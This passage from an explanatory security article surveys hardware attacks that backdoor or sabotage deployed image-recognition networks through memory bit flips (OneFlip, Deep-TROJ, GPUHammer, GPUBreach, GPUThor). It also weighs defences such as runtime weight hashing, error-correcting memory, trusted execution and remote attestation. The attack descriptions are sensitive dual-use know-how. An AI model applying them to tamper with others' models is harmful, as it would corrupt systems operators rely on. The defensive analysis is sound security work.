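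Quantized models are vulnerable too. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, 2025) reports that flipping a single bit in them gave an average attack success rate of 98.9 percent, with no average loss of accuracy.

### Redirecting a block of weights

An attacker can also leave the weights unchanged and alter where the program reads them from, as Ahmed, Zhou and colleagues did in *Deep-TROJ* (2024). A computer's page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical places in memory. Suppose the table lists a block of weights at place 5, or 0101 in binary. If one bit flips, the entry becomes 0111, or 7. The network then uses the weights from place 7 twice and never uses those from place 5, although every stored weight still has its original value.

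In the tests, redirecting five blocks was enough for the attack to work. On nine ImageNet networks, the attack success rate was at least 99.5 percent and accuracy fell by at most 0.63 percentage points. The largest drop on any network was 1.68 points, on CIFAR-100. The trigger was a conspicuous square covering 10 to 14 percent of the picture.

Ahmed and colleagues took the page-table bit flips from earlier research and calculated their effect on the networks. They assumed that each redirected address would replace a block of 128 weights. An ordinary 4-kilobyte page holds 4,096 weights at one byte each, so a redirected address on a normal PC would replace 32 times as many and could reduce accuracy much more.

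### Graphics memory

The PCs in the OneFlip tests used ordinary main memory, but servers often run image models on GPUs, which have their own memory. GPUHammer, which targeted an NVIDIA A6000, was the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. Lin and colleagues found eight bits they could flip and used them to attack five well-known ImageNet networks.

These networks stored their weights in 16 bits. Flipping a weight's highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes 655. The most damaging single flip in each network cut its accuracy from between 57 and 80 percent to 0.12 percent or less. This is sabotage rather than a backdoor, and the operator should notice it quickly because the network gets nearly every picture wrong.

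In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used flipped bits to take over the GPU's page tables, which let an ordinary program read and write all of the GPU's memory. They then changed a single branch in cuBLAS, an NVIDIA library that does the network's arithmetic, and accuracy fell from as much as 80 percent to zero. The weights were unchanged, so even a hash of them in memory would have matched. An attacker with this much access could also write in a prepared backdoor like the live trojan, without first gaining administrator rights.

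Both attacks assumed that error correction was off, and NVIDIA recommended turning it on. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) bypassed error correction by flipping so many bits that more than one sometimes fell in the same small piece of data. Their access pattern flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. After four days of searching for suitable cells, the attack took control of the GPU's memory in under two minutes, and the researchers then used that control to gain administrator access to the whole computer.

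The researchers flipped bits on four NVIDIA cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, but not on the newer cards they tried. They demonstrated the takeover with error correction enabled only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three didn't let them enable it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes that takeover as working on all four.

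NVIDIA published a security notice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that runs shared computing for researchers, the attack has no number in CVE, the public list of known flaws. Operators whose scanners rely on that list could therefore overlook the attack.

### The access each attack needs

| Attack | Access to the machine | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Live trojan | Administrator rights | A copy of the weights |
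| OneFlip | An ordinary program | A copy of the weights, and weak memory cells |
| Deep-TROJ | An ordinary program | A copy of the weights, and flips in the page table |
| GPUHammer and GPUBreach | An ordinary program on the same GPU | Error correction turned off |
| GPUThor | An ordinary program on the same GPU | One of the affected cards |

None of these attackers needs permission to write to the model file, so they would not be stopped by a locked storage bucket or by the strict file permissions that would have protected Husky AI. The risk depends on who else can run programs on the machine.

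A company can therefore prevent most of these attacks by not sharing hardware with strangers. On cloud GPUs, NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer a separate part of the memory. Lin and colleagues say this keeps different customers' data out of the same memory bank, which blocks GPUHammer's attack on another customer's model. The separation would not stop an intruder who breaks into one of the company's own programs on that machine, because the intruder would already be inside the company's part of the memory.

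### Checking the model while it runs

A program can hash the weights in memory at regular intervals and compare the result with the hash in the signed manifest, provided it arranges the weights in the same order as the file. At *Modelstamp*'s speed, hashing the 184-megabyte CIFAR-10 network takes 0.6 seconds. Hashing it once a minute would use about 1 percent of one processor core's time, and hashing it every five seconds would use 12 percent.

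Li and colleagues object that an attacker can flip a bit between two checks. At the hard-hat site, somebody might get through the gate in that minute. But a flipped bit normally stays flipped until something overwrites it, so the next check would raise an alarm, and the program could reload the model from the signed file. MMGuard's hash check runs only when the app prepares its model, so it would miss a change made afterwards.

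The check also has to read the weights through the same addresses that the network uses. If it read the original memory location directly, it would miss a block that Deep-TROJ had redirected. On a GPU, it has to hash the copy in the GPU's memory, as Sentry does.

Johann's test with fixed pictures is a useful addition because it covers the library code as well as the weights. It would expose GPUBreach's edit at once, and it could expose OneFlip's if it compares raw scores. In the stop-sign example, the flip raises the "speed limit" score by about 0.11 even without the trigger. The answer is still "stop", but the change is much larger than the usual rounding differences between runs. A dozen stored pictures would give several chances to detect such a shift.

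These checks work best against attackers who can only run an ordinary program on the machine. An attacker with administrator rights could switch them off, or restore the original weights just before each check.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it repair damage. A simple version would store every bit three times, so a 0 becomes 000. If one bit flips and leaves 010, the memory takes a majority vote and restores the 0. If two flip and leave 011, the vote gives 1, and the correction produces the wrong value.

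The A6000 uses an error-correcting code that needs less extra memory, about one byte for every 16. It can repair one flipped bit in those 16 bytes and detect two, but it may miss three or more, or repair them wrongly. It would normally repair OneFlip's single flip before the flip could do any harm. Lin and colleagues found that the code takes up 6.5 percent of the A6000's memory and slows machine learning tasks by 3 to 10 percent.

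GPUThor exploited the limits of this code. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues found 387 places in a small part of the four cards' memory where two bits flipped together, and two places where three did. Detecting a double flip isn't enough, because the card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the running program, which can use the corrupted data in the meantime. Even if the attacker doesn't gain control this way, the card has to be reset. The A6000 averaged about one such crash an hour under attack, and recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes.

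Error correction is still worth having, since it stops the simpler attacks and counts the errors it repairs. A sudden rise in that count may mean somebody is hammering the memory, but the operator has to react early because the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Stronger codes and memory that counts accesses to each row would give better protection, but an operator can't add them to an existing card.

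None of this helps against the live trojan, because when an administrator writes a new weight, the memory calculates new extra bits to match it, as it does for any legitimate change.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, like the one Microsoft uses for face matching, can prevent an administrator from accessing the weights. On phones, the isolated area is often small and has limited access to the chips that speed up neural networks, so many designs put only part of the model inside.

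Keeping part of a model in protected hardware is usually enough to keep the model secret, but not to prevent tampering. Huang and colleagues describe NNSplitter, which hides just 0.002 percent of the weights in protected hardware. A thief who copies the rest gets a model that is right only 10 percent of the time. But the other 99.998 percent of the weights are in ordinary memory, and Costales and colleagues needed to change only 0.002 percent of a network's weights to add a backdoor.

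The survey's summary table lists all 19 systems based on trusted execution environments as stopping model theft, but none as stopping tampering. However, the survey's descriptions do mention some integrity checks. TSQP keeps a small set of essential numbers inside the isolated area and monitors the integrity of work done outside it, which SecDeep also checks. Systems that run the entire model in isolation should also block the live trojan, because an administrator can't edit memory that the main operating system can't reach.

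The costs vary with how much work happens in isolation:

| System | What it isolates | Reported cost | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | A whole language model | First word 5.2–28.3% later, later words 1.3–4.9% slower | Secrecy, and integrity against the main operating system |
| TensorShield | The most revealing weights | 23 to 85 minutes of measurements before use | Secrecy |
| ARROWCLOAK | The information needed to unscramble a language model's results | About 46% more running time than the same design without scrambling | Secrecy |

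TensorShield runs up to 25 times as fast as earlier isolated designs, which shows how much isolation can slow a model down. The figures for language models are only a rough guide to image recognition, where a model is usually much smaller and produces its output in one step.

Isolation also doesn't automatically stop Rowhammer, which changes memory without sending a write request that the hardware could refuse. Some systems, such as GuardiaNN, encrypt the model whenever it is in ordinary memory, but a flipped bit in the encrypted data would still change the decrypted weights. Depending on the cipher, it would scramble several weights or flip only the corresponding bit. To detect the change, the isolated program also needs to check the data's integrity.

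### Remote attestation

A company can't see what is running on an off-site camera, and an intruder could make the camera report anything. With remote attestation, protected hardware in the camera measures the software and signs the result with a key that the main operating system can't use.

Suppose the hash of the genuine program and model is 4. The office sends a random number, 3, and the hardware adds it to the hash to get 7. With the toy key from the first section, the hardware raises 7 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 28. The office cubes 28, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 7, which is the expected 4 plus the 3 it sent. If someone had altered the model so that its hash was 5, the office would get 8 instead. The random number is different each time, so an intruder can't record a good report and send it again later.

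Offline Model Guard, one of the systems that Huang and colleagues describe, uses attestation before delivering a model. The isolated area on the phone must first prove that it is running the right program. The developer then sends the encrypted model, which the phone decrypts inside that area.

Attestation at start-up has the same weakness as a signature check at load time, because it cannot detect a bit that flips an hour later. The office can request a new report every few minutes, but this helps only if the hardware measures the weights in memory again each time instead of signing its original measurement. Hashing then takes most of the time, about 0.6 seconds for a 184-megabyte model at the speed above. Each report also needs a signature and a short exchange over the network.

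After a failed report, the office can stop trusting the camera, though this doesn't repair it. If the gate opens only on a command from the office, it will stay shut when an intruder alters the camera's model or blocks its reports.
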